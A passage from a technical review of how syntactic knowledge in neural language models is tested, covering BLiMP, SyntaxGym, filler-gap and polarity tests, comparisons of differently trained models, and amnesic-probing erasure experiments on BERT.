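| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last column shows a loss of hierarchy. An erasure study of hierarchy should therefore report the four combinations separately, alongside simple agreement with no second noun. It should also separate prepositional phrases from object relative clauses and include sentences like the one about the bankers. BLiMP alone isn't enough, because a model that had lost all its structure could still pass by making the verb agree with the first noun. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that four of BLiMP's six subject-verb sets put the subject right beside the verb, and that in the other two the correct noun always comes first.

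### Negative polarity items

The licensor of a word like "ever" must c-command it in the syntax tree, which roughly means that the smallest larger phrase around the licensor must also contain "ever". In "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous", the phrase beginning with "no" is the subject of the whole sentence, which contains "ever". In the ungrammatical "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous", "no security guards" is the subject of the relative clause, which ends before "have ever" and so doesn't contain "ever".

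A model can judge some uses of "ever" correctly by accepting the word whenever a licensor, such as a negative word or "only", has come earlier. This shortcut works when the ungrammatical sentence has no licensor, as in "Even Bill would ever complain" against "Only Bill would ever complain". It fails on "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes", where the licensor is misplaced. The grammatical partner is "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes", so "only" comes before "ever" in both sentences. A rule that looked for a licensor close to "ever" would choose the ungrammatical one.

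BLiMP has both kinds of pair for "only" and for "not". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) reports these accuracies, in percent. The 5-gram model uses counts of sequences of up to five words.

| | "Only" absent | "Only" misplaced | "Not" absent | "Not" misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 57 | 30 | 93 | 45 |
| LSTM | 93 | 36 | 100 | 23 |
| Transformer-XL | 80 | 45 | 99 | 53 |
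| GPT-2 | 100 | 85 | 89 | 95 |
| People | 92 | 72 | 93 | 81 |

The LSTM seems to have mastered negative polarity except in pairs where the licensor is in the wrong place. GPT-2 does well on both kinds of pair, but its 95 percent accuracy for a misplaced "not" is weaker evidence than its 85 percent for "only", because a model could recognize the grammatical sentence by the sequence "not ever", as in BLiMP's example "Those turtles that are boring April could not ever break those couches". The "only" pairs also contain a cue, since the grammatical sentence begins with the licensor. Putting "The editor said that" in front of both sentences would remove that cue.

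Negative polarity also depends on meaning. On one popular theory, "ever" is allowed where a statement about a larger set carries over to its subsets. "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris", but "I have been to France" doesn't imply "I have been to Paris". So an erasure might lower polarity scores by damaging the model's representation of what "only" or "not" means. Pairs with an absent licensor would reveal this damage, because judging them requires that meaning but little of the sentence's tree.

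### Five tests of BERT on the same phenomenon

Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, tested the large version of BERT on negative polarity in five ways. They generated 136,000 sentences covering nine kinds of licensing environment, including negation, conditionals and questions. For all but simple questions, they independently varied whether the sentence had a licensor, whether "ever" or a similar word was in the licensor's scope, and whether that word was a negative polarity item at all. For example, "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery" is grammatical. Replacing "wonder whether" with "say that" removes the licensor, moving "ever" in front of "wonder" takes it out of the licensor's scope, and changing "ever" to "often" makes every version grammatical.

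| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | BERT, after extra training, labels single sentences | Perfect if trained on the same environment; much weaker on simple questions if trained only on the others |
| Absolute pairs | The same classifier must label both sentences of a pair correctly | Near perfect when the pair differs in "ever"; worse when it differs in licensor or scope |
| Gradient pairs | The same classifier must only rate the grammatical sentence higher | Near perfect for item, licensor and scope |
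| Masked word | BERT, with no extra training, predicts the word that differs | 76 to 93 percent when that word is the polarity item; more variable when it is the licensor |
| Probes | A small classifier reads features from BERT's vectors | Near perfect for presence of a licensor; inconsistent for scope |

The probes in "Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language" suggest that BERT represents which words are licensors better than how far their influence reaches. Detecting a licensor takes no syntax, since a baseline that received the sentence as an unordered bag of words did it almost perfectly. The paper notes that gradient pairs alone might lead one to conclude that BERT's knowledge of polarity was nearly perfect.

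The masked-word test is the most relevant to erasure because it is the only one of the five that uses BERT's own word predictions. It did not cover scope, since it needs pairs that differ in a single word. The other tests did include scope pairs, but these have a weakness. In the example above, the ungrammatical sentence has "ever" before "whether", so word order is enough to reject it. The researchers partly made up for this with 104 hand-written sentences from a 2019 study by Ethan Wilcox and coauthors, some of which have the polarity item after its licensor but outside its scope. On those sentences, a classifier trained on examples from the linguistics literature beat classifiers trained on the generated sentences, although it did worse on most of the generated ones. This could be because the classifiers trained on generated sentences had learned a rule about word order, but nobody tested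 that explanation.

An erasure study should report absent-licensor and misplaced-licensor pairs separately, because a single polarity score is close to useless. The misplaced licensor should come before "ever". "Ever" is better than "any", which people accept in more contexts. Raters agreed with the intended labels on 87 percent of the sentences with "ever" and 78 percent of those with "any". It also helps to measure surprisal at "often" in the same two contexts and subtract that difference from the difference at "ever", which leaves the part specific to polarity.

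### Filler-gap dependencies

The test in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) is based on a similar subtraction. A filler such as "what" requires a gap later in the sentence, and a gap requires a filler. Each test sentence therefore has four versions, with both a filler and a gap, only the filler, only the gap, or neither. This table shows invented surprisals for the word "at".

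| Version | Sentence | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| a: no filler, no gap | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | 3 |
| b: filler, no gap | *I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | 5 |
| c: no filler, gap | *I know that the lion devoured at sunrise | 9 |
| d: filler, gap | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise | 4 |

Asterisks mark the ungrammatical versions. The measure is the interaction

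$$I = (S_b - S_a) - (S_d - S_c) = (5-3) - (4-9) = 7 \text{ bits}.$$

The first bracket is the extra surprise that "what" causes when no gap follows, and the second is the amount by which "what" reduces surprise when a gap does follow. If the model treats fillers and gaps as unrelated, $I$ is zero. An erasure that adds 2 bits to all four versions leaves $I$ at 7.

The subtraction also cancels a bias toward "that", which can distort results on simple pairs. Some of BLiMP's filler-gap sets contrast "that" with a word like "who". When the sentence has no gap, "that" is correct ("Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad"), and GPT-2 scores 97 percent. When it has a gap, "who" is correct ("Nina has learned who most men sound like"), and GPT-2 scores 56 percent, while people score 77. The LSTM drops from 97 to 43. A model that always made "that" more probable would score 100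 percent without a gap and 0 with one. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues cite these sets in warning against concluding much from one kind of pair. In the interaction, the effect of replacing "that" with "what" appears once in each bracket, so it cancels.

Wilcox and colleagues tested two LSTMs, and both showed an interaction between filler and gap for subject, object and indirect-object gaps. Adding up to twelve words between the filler and the gap did not consistently weaken it. A 5-gram model's interaction was exactly zero. The LSTMs' interaction also shrank when the clause already had another gap, which is correct because one filler normally licenses only one gap.

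A model could match fillers to gaps without representing the sentence as a tree. It could set a flag on reading "what", then predict a missing phrase until it reaches the first gap and clears the flag. This method fails at islands, which are parts of a sentence that can't contain the gap for a filler outside them. "I know what the librarian placed on the wrong shelf" is grammatical, but "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the wrong ..." is not, because the gap is inside an "after" clause. The flag would still be set in that clause, so the interaction between filler and gap would be as large as in the grammatical sentence. It should be smaller in a model that represents islands.

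In both LSTMs, the filler's effect on the expectation of a gap shrank inside such clauses, and in seven of eight comparisons involving relative clauses. Neither model learned that a gap cannot sit inside a phrase attached to the subject, as in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction". *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) found that models carried expectations about gender into islands where they did not carry the filler, so they were not simply losing track of everything inside a complicated structure. The models had also learned that the filler must stand above the gap in the syntax tree. In "The guard who asked what happened said that the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" comes before the gap but is buried in a relative clause, so it cannot fill the gap. Linguists still disagree about whether islands are part of the grammar or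 a side effect of how hard such sentences are to process.

Suppose the interaction is 7 bits in an ordinary clause and 1 bit in a matched island. If erasure destroys the structural limit but leaves something like the flag, both values become 7. If it destroys the link between filler and gap, both become 0. Either way, the difference between the two clauses, the usual measure of an island effect, falls from 6 bits to 0. An erasure study should therefore report the interaction separately for islands and ordinary clauses, along with a control like the one for gender. When only the structural limit is lost, a gap in an island becomes less surprising, but this would hardly affect perplexity because ordinary text has very few ungrammatical gaps.

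All these sentences are embedded questions, but English also uses gaps in other constructions. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) compares an LSTM with versions trained on text with extra clefts or extra sentences with a fronted topic. To show that erasure removed filler-gap structure in general, a study would need to test several such constructions.

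### How researchers build and score the collections

Linzen and colleagues used natural sentences, but hard cases are rare in natural text and parsers make more mistakes on them. Marvin and Linzen instead wrote templates and filled them with every combination of words from a small vocabulary, which gave about 350,000 pairs covering agreement, reflexive pronouns and polarity. BLiMP's templates draw on more than 3,000 words. For each of its 67 sets, twenty people judged five pairs. The majority judgment matched the intended label for 96.4 percent of pairs, and individual judgments matched it 88.6 percent of the time.

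BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences. For some sets, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues also compared the probabilities of only the critical word. The averages were about the same, but individual results could differ. Transformer-XL did much worse on subject-verb agreement when whole sentences were compared, apparently because the words after the verb often reversed a correct ranking at the verb.

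*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) presents the 34 test suites behind SyntaxGym, an online testing platform. Most suites have 20 to 30 items. Each item has several versions, usually four, and a model passes an item only if every predicted inequality between surprisals holds. One suite uses sentences that mislead the reader. Version A of one item is "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home." Versions B, C and D replace "kicked" with "forgotten", "who was kicked" and "who was forgotten". The suite measures surprisal at "found" in each version.

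In A, "kicked" looks like the main verb until the reader reaches "found". "Forgotten" cannot be the main verb, and "who was" also prevents the misreading. So "found" should be less surprising in B and C than in A, and the gap between C and D should be smaller than the gap between A and B. Surprisals of 12, 8, 7 and 6 bits meet all three conditions. If erasure lowered only D's surprisal, from 6 bits to 2, the gap between C and D would grow from 1 bit to 5, exceeding the 4-bit gap between A and B. The model would then fail the item despite predicting "found" better in D.

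These strict criteria are hard to pass by accident. Guessing scores about 25 percent overall, and Hu, Gauthier and colleagues designed most suites so that a 5-gram model could do no better than chance. A fall to 50 percent therefore doesn't mean the same thing as it does on BLiMP, where 50 percent is chance. The score also doesn't show which inequality failed, so after an erasure it helps to report the result for each inequality, along with the surprisals.

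### Objections to templates and averages

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that template sentences are so uniform that success on them shows little. For each BLiMP set, they wrote a simple rule based on word order or the presence of certain words, and these rules averaged 84 percent accuracy. Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary, was even easier. One of its island sets can be solved by always choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the". They also trained 5-gram models on speech addressed to children. These models beat BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same text, on about a third of BLiMP's sets.

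The BLiMP paper had anticipated part of this objection. A 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words scored 61 percent overall, against 81.5 for GPT-2, so counts of short sequences are not enough for most of the benchmark. The hand-written rules had an advantage over the 5-gram model, since the people who wrote them knew the answers and could use a new rule for each set. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that language models use such rules, only that this is difficult to rule out. I think the objection is serious for rules that work in ordinary English, such as agreeing with the first noun, but much less serious for the rule about the third-last word, which nothing in a model's training would reward.

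They recommend sentences that linguists wrote by hand for a journal and a textbook, which are more varied and more plausible. These still need a baseline, because on pairs made from them, a model based on three-word sequences did about as well as the BabyBERTa models once its scores were corrected for word frequency. Another response is to go back to natural text. For *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made more than 128,000 agreement pairs by changing the number, person or gender marking in parsed sentences from 101 languages. They also used the parsed text to check that a change produces an error. In Turkish it often doesn't, because plural subjects usually take singular verbs. But attractors are scarce in natural text, so an erasure study would have to pick out the sentences that contain them.

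Sets that a simple rule can solve are still useful as controls in an erasure study. If an edit lowers accuracy only on the sets such rules can't solve, a loss of structure becomes a better explanation than general damage. Averaging over all the sets would hide this pattern. For example, if erasure cut accuracy on BLiMP's two attractor sets from 90 percent to 50 and changed nothing else, the average for subject-verb agreement would fall by about 13 points, and the average over all 67 sets by 1.2.

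### How models score by category

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models, the type that includes BERT and GPT-2, and collected BLiMP scores from 25 of the articles. The median score was above 85 percent in every agreement category, but below 75 percent for polarity, islands, binding (which noun a pronoun can refer to), argument structure, quantifiers, and control and raising. The best model matched or beat people in seven of eleven categories. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others.

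They also gathered 1,557 accuracy scores from studies that did not use benchmarks, covering 113 languages. Accuracy was again above average for agreement, but below average for negation and polarity and for hierarchical structure. These studies used different materials, so the comparison is rougher. The review stops at July 2025 and relies heavily on older models; 58 percent of the results come from BERT and its variants. Graichen and colleagues also criticize BLiMP's equally weighted averages, which can hide differences in difficulty between the cases they combine.

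For erasure, the category scores matter mainly as starting points. The LSTM that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues tested scored 47 percent on islands and 52 percent on polarity with nothing erased. Both averages were already at chance, so no edit could have shown a loss of structure in them. GPT-2 started at 71 percent on islands and 79 percent on polarity, so those scores could fall, but not as far as its 89 percent on subject-verb agreement. A larger drop in agreement than in islands might therefore reflect only their different starting scores.

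## Comparisons of models trained differently

Targeted test suites would add little if models with better perplexity always had better grammar too. Researchers can test whether they do, without erasing anything, by training models in different ways and measuring both.

### Architecture and corpus size

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network and a 5-gram model on newswire corpora of about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens. The LSTM and GPT-2 (OpenAI's architecture, but trained from scratch) saw only text. The ON-LSTM is a variant of the LSTM whose design favors nested groupings. The recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, learns to generate each sentence together with its syntax tree, and an automatic parser supplied the trees for its training. Each model's syntactic score is its average accuracy on the 34 suites. These are the perplexities on a shared held-out text:

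| Model | 1 million | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98 | 66 | 59 | 57 |
| ON-LSTM | 72 | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| RNNG | 122 | 87 | 71 | 70 |
| GPT-2 | 530 | 183 | 37 | 32 |
| 5-gram | 240 | 159 | 126 | 106 |

The RNNG had a higher perplexity than the LSTM on every corpus but a clearly higher average syntactic score. This is the study's cleanest contrast, because both models predict whole words from the same vocabulary. On the largest corpus, GPT-2's perplexity was less than half the RNNG's, a difference of 1.1 bits per word. But averaged over the four corpora, GPT-2 and the RNNG did about as well on the syntactic test suites as Transformer-XL, trained on 103 million tokens, and another LSTM, trained on 800 million. The 5-gram model's perplexity more than halved between the smallest corpus and the largest, while its syntactic score stayed close to chance.

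GPT-2 differs from the other models in tokenization as well as architecture. It builds words from pieces, which OpenAI had chosen using a much larger corpus. When Hu, Gauthier and colleagues retrained it on whole words, its perplexity was still good but its syntactic score fell sharply. They call this result preliminary, but if it holds up, changing the tokenizer alone can sharply lower a model's syntactic score while its perplexity stays good.

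They also fitted a regression to see whether architecture or corpus size mattered more for the syntactic score. Both had a statistically significant effect. Leaving out architecture worsened the fit only slightly more than leaving out corpus size did (an AIC of −574 against −581, where lower is better). The largest corpus was tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what happens with billions of tokens.

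Comparing perplexities across the columns of the table is risky because the models' vocabularies differ. Words that occurred only once in the training corpus were replaced with labels such as "unknown word ending in -ed". Vocabulary size ranged from about 24,000 word types for the smallest corpus to 170,000 for the largest. A label is easier to predict than the exact word because its probability covers every word it stands for.

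The ON-LSTM's perplexity rises from 54.0 on 5 million tokens to 56.4 on 42 million, an increase of only 0.06 bits per word. The larger vocabulary could account for all of this apparent decline in performance. It would be enough if the model had to predict one more word in every hundred rather than a label, and each of those words took 6 more bits. GPT-2 never uses the labels and has to spell out every rare word, so its advantage in perplexity is probably larger than the table suggests.

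### Training on syntax trees

A better comparison would keep the architecture and vocabulary fixed. Qian, Naseem and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, did this with the small GPT-2 architecture. They trained an ordinary version on the two larger newswire corpora and several others that also learned from syntax trees. One version generates the tree and the words as a single sequence. Another does the same, but two attention heads in each layer can look only at certain parts of the tree built so far. (An attention head lets a token draw on the vectors of other tokens, giving each a weight.)

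On the largest corpus, the ordinary model scored 66.5 percent on the syntactic suites, the version that generated trees scored 72.3, and the one with restricted heads scored 74.8. On a tenth of BLiMP, they scored 70.8, 75.1 and 75.3 respectively. Qian and colleagues report that models trained on the same corpus had very similar perplexities. Trees helped most consistently with agreement and negative polarity, but seemed to hurt slightly on suites that test whether a model expects a whole clause or phrase.

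The match in perplexity is only approximate. For a model that generates trees, the probability of a sentence should be summed over every tree the sentence could have, but Qian and colleagues counted only the reference tree. This underestimates the sentence's probability, so the tree models' true perplexity may have been lower than reported. Part of their advantage on the suites could therefore reflect better prediction.

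The two studies also got different results on how much additional training text helps. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues found that GPT-2 trained on 14 or 42 million tokens did about as well on the suites as OpenAI's version, which was trained on over a hundred times as much text. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's version scored 80.8 percent, 14 points above the ordinary model trained on the largest corpus.

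Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, tested the idea on larger models. They put brackets into the training text as extra tokens, so that "Cats chase mice" becomes "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)", where S marks a sentence and VP a verb phrase. Extra tokens also give a model more computation per word. To control for this, they trained other models with meaningless pause tokens after each word. These are results for models with 500 million parameters, trained on BBC News:

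| Training text | Perplexity | Syntactic suites | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 14.0 | 80.9% | 72.3% |
| Words with two pauses after each | 14.0 | 78.2% | 72.7% |
| Words with brackets | 13.9 | 83.4% | 82.8% |
| Words with brackets, attention restricted by the tree | 15.5 | 79.6% | 83.3% |

Brackets improved BLiMP accuracy by more than ten points while perplexity barely changed. The model with restricted attention had a perplexity 10 percent higher than the words-only model, but its BLiMP accuracy was 11 points higher. It did slightly worse than the words-only model on the syntactic suites, so the two targeted measures also ranked the two models differently. The suite average combines large differences in opposite directions. The model with restricted attention scored 84 percent on agreement, against 65 for the words-only model, but 74 against 95 on suites about expecting a whole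 clause or phrase.

Some of the BLiMP gain may come from the scoring method. A bracket model scores a BLiMP sentence by adding up the probabilities of up to 300 trees proposed by an outside parser. The parser helps the model choose correctly if it proposes worse trees for ungrammatical sentences. On the syntactic suites, the bracket models search for trees themselves. But the parser is unlikely to explain the whole BLiMP gain, because brackets added more than ten points on both BLiMP and the syntactic suites in models with 100 million parameters.

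The advantage was much smaller for models with a billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Brackets raised BLiMP accuracy from 79.7 to 81.8 percent and the suite score from 88.0 to 90.0. The words-only model scored slightly higher on agreement, with 87.7 percent against 86.0. Wang, Tu and colleagues caution that the training text also changed, so their results do not isolate the effect of size. Still, the results are consistent with large models learning from plain text much of what the brackets supply.

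### Filtering and shuffling the training text

Other researchers remove information from the training text instead of adding it. Jaap Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), introduces filtered-corpus training. The researcher deletes all sentences containing a certain construction, trains a model on the rest, and tests it on BLiMP pairs for that construction. Accuracy generally fell only a little. Transformers had better perplexity than comparable LSTMs but were no better at generalizing to constructions missing from their training text.

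Some linguists argue that children hear too few examples of certain constructions to learn them from experience alone. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tests this argument by removing direct examples of such constructions from language models' training text. This had limited and inconsistent effects. LSTMs got worse at "wanna" contraction, for instance, while transformers seemed to improve. One suggested explanation is that some of the filtering removed complex sentences, which made the remaining text easier to learn from.

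Shuffling the words in training sentences destroys far more evidence about phrase structure than filtering, which withholds examples of a construction but leaves plenty of other evidence. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order. For some versions, they kept runs of up to four words intact. As a baseline, they trained another version on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so that even the words within a "sentence" were unrelated.

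They then tested the models on text in its normal order. The paraphrase task below includes further training on normally ordered examples. The parsing probe is a small nonlinear network that predicts syntactic links from the model's vectors. In the last two columns, the model must prefer the correct word in a masked position. All figures are percentages.

| Training text | Paraphrase task | Parsing probe | Agreement in Wikipedia | Marvin and Linzen's pairs |
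|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 94 | 87 | 91 | 88 |
| Four-word runs shuffled | 94 | 86 | 67 | 71 |
| Single words shuffled | 90 | 79 | 59 | 71 |
| Random words | 59 | 80 | 65 | 50 |

Shuffling runs of four words hardly affected results on the paraphrase task or the probe, but it lowered agreement accuracy by 24 points. The Wikipedia sentences all have at least one noun between the subject and the verb, and Sinha and colleagues balanced singular and plural verbs so that guessing would score 50 percent. The shuffled models kept more of their accuracy on Marvin and Linzen's pairs, probably because some of them can be solved without word order. If a sentence contains only one noun, for example, knowing which words are present is enough to choose the verb.

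The probe scored 80 percent on the model trained on random words instead of real sentences. Most of the probe's success therefore can't be evidence that the model learned syntax during pretraining. The probe itself is trained on parsed sentences, from which it can learn a good deal about which kinds of words usually go together.

Targeted tests did not always distinguish the models either. In a third agreement test, which replaces words with random ones of the same grammatical type, the normal model scored 69 percent and the model trained on fully shuffled sentences scored 68 percent. Scores varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 12 and 14 points. Anyone using only this test might have concluded that word order made no difference.

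Perplexity would not provide a fair comparison between these models, because shuffling makes the text itself less predictable. Suppose a sentence has $N$ different words. A perfect left-to-right model has to pay for which words occur and for their order. If normal order costs $R$ bits once the words are known, and shuffling makes all $N!$ orders equally likely, then the average surprise per word rises by

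$$\frac{\log_2 N! - R}{N}.$$

For ten words, $\log_2 N!$ is 21.8 bits. If $R$ is 5 bits, the increase is 1.68 bits per word, and a perplexity of 20 becomes 64. Even a model that had learned everything there was to learn from the shuffled text could not do better. The calculation is different for a masked model, but shuffling still makes prediction harder because it removes the clues that neighboring words provide. Testing every model on normally ordered text would remove this difference in entropy, but such text would be unfamiliar to the models trained on shuffled text. A higher perplexity could reflect that unfamiliarity as well as a lack of grammatical knowledge.

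### Probe scores across models

Shuffling left probe scores high and agreement scores low within one family of models. Agarwal and colleagues found that syntax-probe scores also do not predict BLiMP accuracy across unrelated models. For the structural probe, a score ten points higher went with BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher (p = 0.12), and for a probe that predicts the head of each word, the slope was zero. On subject-verb agreement alone, the slopes for all three probes were slightly but not significantly negative.

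They also compared the probe and the model sentence by sentence. On two hard agreement sets and two hard filler-gap sets, they checked whether the structural probe recovered the most important syntactic link, such as the link from subject to verb. On three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success matched the model's success on only 40 to 60 percent of pairs, while two unrelated coin flips would match on 50 percent. They then tried the probe's score for the whole sentence. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models, out of 32, for which this score was significantly higher on pairs the model got right.

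The study could have missed a modest relation, since it covered 32 models and their BLiMP accuracy varied fairly little. It is still good evidence that a probe score is a poor substitute for a behavioral test. It is weaker evidence that syntactic structure in the vectors makes no difference, because all the models may have had enough of it that having more did not matter.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

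Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found the same lack of correlation and then changed the structure directly. In BERT, some attention heads specialize in syntactic relations, for example by linking a verb to its object. Across training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the strength of this pattern did not correlate with the models' abilities. To find out whether it mattered at all, Chen and colleagues trained BERT models with an additional term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

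$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary masked-word loss, the sum covers pairs of syntactically linked words, and $\gamma$ is based on the largest attention weight between the two words across all heads. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 training steps.

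| Syntactic attention | Masked-word loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Rewarding syntactic attention harmed word prediction the most but did not lower BLiMP accuracy. Penalizing it harmed word prediction less but lowered BLiMP accuracy by seven points. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was 86 percent higher than the normal model's when syntactic attention was rewarded and 28 percent higher when it was penalized. Ranking the two models by loss alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for grammar.

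The comparison also makes it less likely that worse prediction alone caused the BLiMP drop, but doesn't rule it out, since the reward may have protected grammar while damaging other abilities. A neutral control would raise the loss to 2.02 without encouraging or discouraging syntactic attention.

The timing of changes during normal training suggests that syntactic attention helps models acquire grammar. The loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Near the start of this fall, the attention heads abruptly specialized, and BLiMP accuracy began rising sharply soon afterward. When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither change clearly appeared. Applying it only briefly at the start slightly improved the loss, but the improvement was no longer significant after longer training. In the models trained with the reward, BLiMP accuracy began rising sharply before the attention pattern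 had fully developed, so a model may need the pattern only at some minimum strength. That would explain why suppressing the pattern hurts even though its strength doesn't correlate with ability among normal models.

The penalized model's 67 percent is well above chance. The penalty applies to direct attention between linked words, so information can still travel through other tokens. Chen and colleagues note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it would have learned through syntactic attention.

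### Learning a skill and using it

Chen and colleagues' experiment concerns what BERT needs in order to learn grammar, which can differ from what it uses once trained. If a model needs syntactic attention early in training but later depends on something else, penalizing that attention from the start would prevent the model from learning grammar, while removing it from the finished model would do little harm. Conversely, a model trained under the penalty might learn agreement by another method and score as well as a normal model, even if the normal model depends entirely on its syntactic heads.

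Comparisons between separately trained models show that better word prediction does not always come with better grammatical accuracy. They do not show what a particular model relies on, which researchers can only learn by intervening on that model. For example, the RNNG's high syntactic score is not evidence that GPT-2 builds trees internally, and the shuffled RoBERTa's poor agreement is not evidence about how the normal RoBERTa chooses a verb.

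Chen and colleagues point out that a trained network may fail after such an intervention because the edit puts it in a state that never occurred in training, or because the removed component was entangled with others. The failure would look like reliance on the removed information even if the network did not use it. But erasure avoids the problems with comparing perplexities, since the edit changes neither the test text nor the vocabulary.

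## Erasure experiments scored by general word prediction

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in the best-known experiments of this kind. They erased six kinds of label from BERT, including dependency labels, parts of speech and phrase boundaries, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

### Amnesic probing and its two controls

Elazar and colleagues ran BERT on annotated text and collected the final-layer vectors of 100,000 tokens. They applied INLP until a new classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited vectors to BERT's output layer, which turns each vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and compared word prediction accuracy before and after the edit.

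Each round of INLP removes as many directions as there are labels. There are 41 dependency labels, so eighteen rounds removed 738 of the 768 dimensions. BERT might well fail after losing that many, whatever information they contained. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of directions at random. If random removal does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the erased property.

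Erasure might also remove information that merely correlates with the label. To check this, the researchers attached 32 numbers encoding the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the loss.

These are the word accuracies, in percent, when BERT could see the word it had to predict:

| Erased label | Directions removed | Before | After erasure | After random removal | After restoring the label |
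|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing dependency labels lowered the score by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82. Only the 5-point difference is evidence about dependency labels in particular, and I would not put much weight on it, because both models could barely predict words afterward. The result for coarse part of speech is much clearer: erasing it lowered the score by 32 points, compared with 4 for random removal.

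Restoring the label can push accuracy above its starting point because the correct label is a clue to the word. When Elazar and colleagues attached labels to unedited vectors, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points, so the fair target is about 97 or 98 percent. Accuracy reaches that target with coarse part-of-speech labels but falls more than 20 points short with dependency labels, and Elazar and colleagues accept that the edit must also have removed unrelated features.

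Erasing phrase boundaries, the most structural of the six properties, did not harm BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process this information in an earlier layer. That is plausible, since the final-layer vector only has to be used to choose a word. The result is therefore weak evidence that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries.

Hiding the word is a better test because BERT then has to infer it from context. Erasing dependency labels with INLP lowered accuracy from 57.0 percent to 4.7, and so did removing random directions. INLP had nominally removed 820 directions, more than the vector has dimensions. Removing that many random directions leaves nothing of the vector, and INLP had evidently left almost nothing. An empty vector produces the same output at every position, so 4.7 percent is probably the score for always guessing one common word.

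Restoring the dependency labels to these emptied vectors raised accuracy to 20.5 percent, which suggests how much the label alone reveals about a hidden word. The restoration test is therefore lenient when words are hidden. Restoring coarse part of speech raised accuracy to 66.5 percent, above the original 57.0, because BERT no longer had to infer the missing word's part of speech. A gain that large could hide the loss of much other information.

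Erasing phrase boundaries had a small effect on the prediction of hidden words. Erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal.

### The same experiment with milder erasers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that amnesic probing assumes an eraser can remove one property without disturbing the others. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP can fail to do this even under ideal conditions. Suppose a vector divides into features for the label and features for the task, and the label features predict the label perfectly. The widest-margin classifier will still give some weight to the task features if they help separate the examples nearest the boundary. This tilts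 the direction along which INLP projects, so the projection mixes the two kinds of feature, and after enough rounds INLP can shrink the whole vector to zero.

Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that did not use a concept. Afterward, these classifiers either did worse at their task or began to use the concept. Accuracy can therefore fall even when a classifier did not rely on the erased property.

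Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the problem in BERT with separate probes. They scored each edit for completeness (how thoroughly it changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties), and used the harmonic mean of the two as a reliability score. INLP and another linear eraser scored far lower than edits that flip a property to its opposite value. The comparison did not include mean projection or LEACE, which change the representations less.

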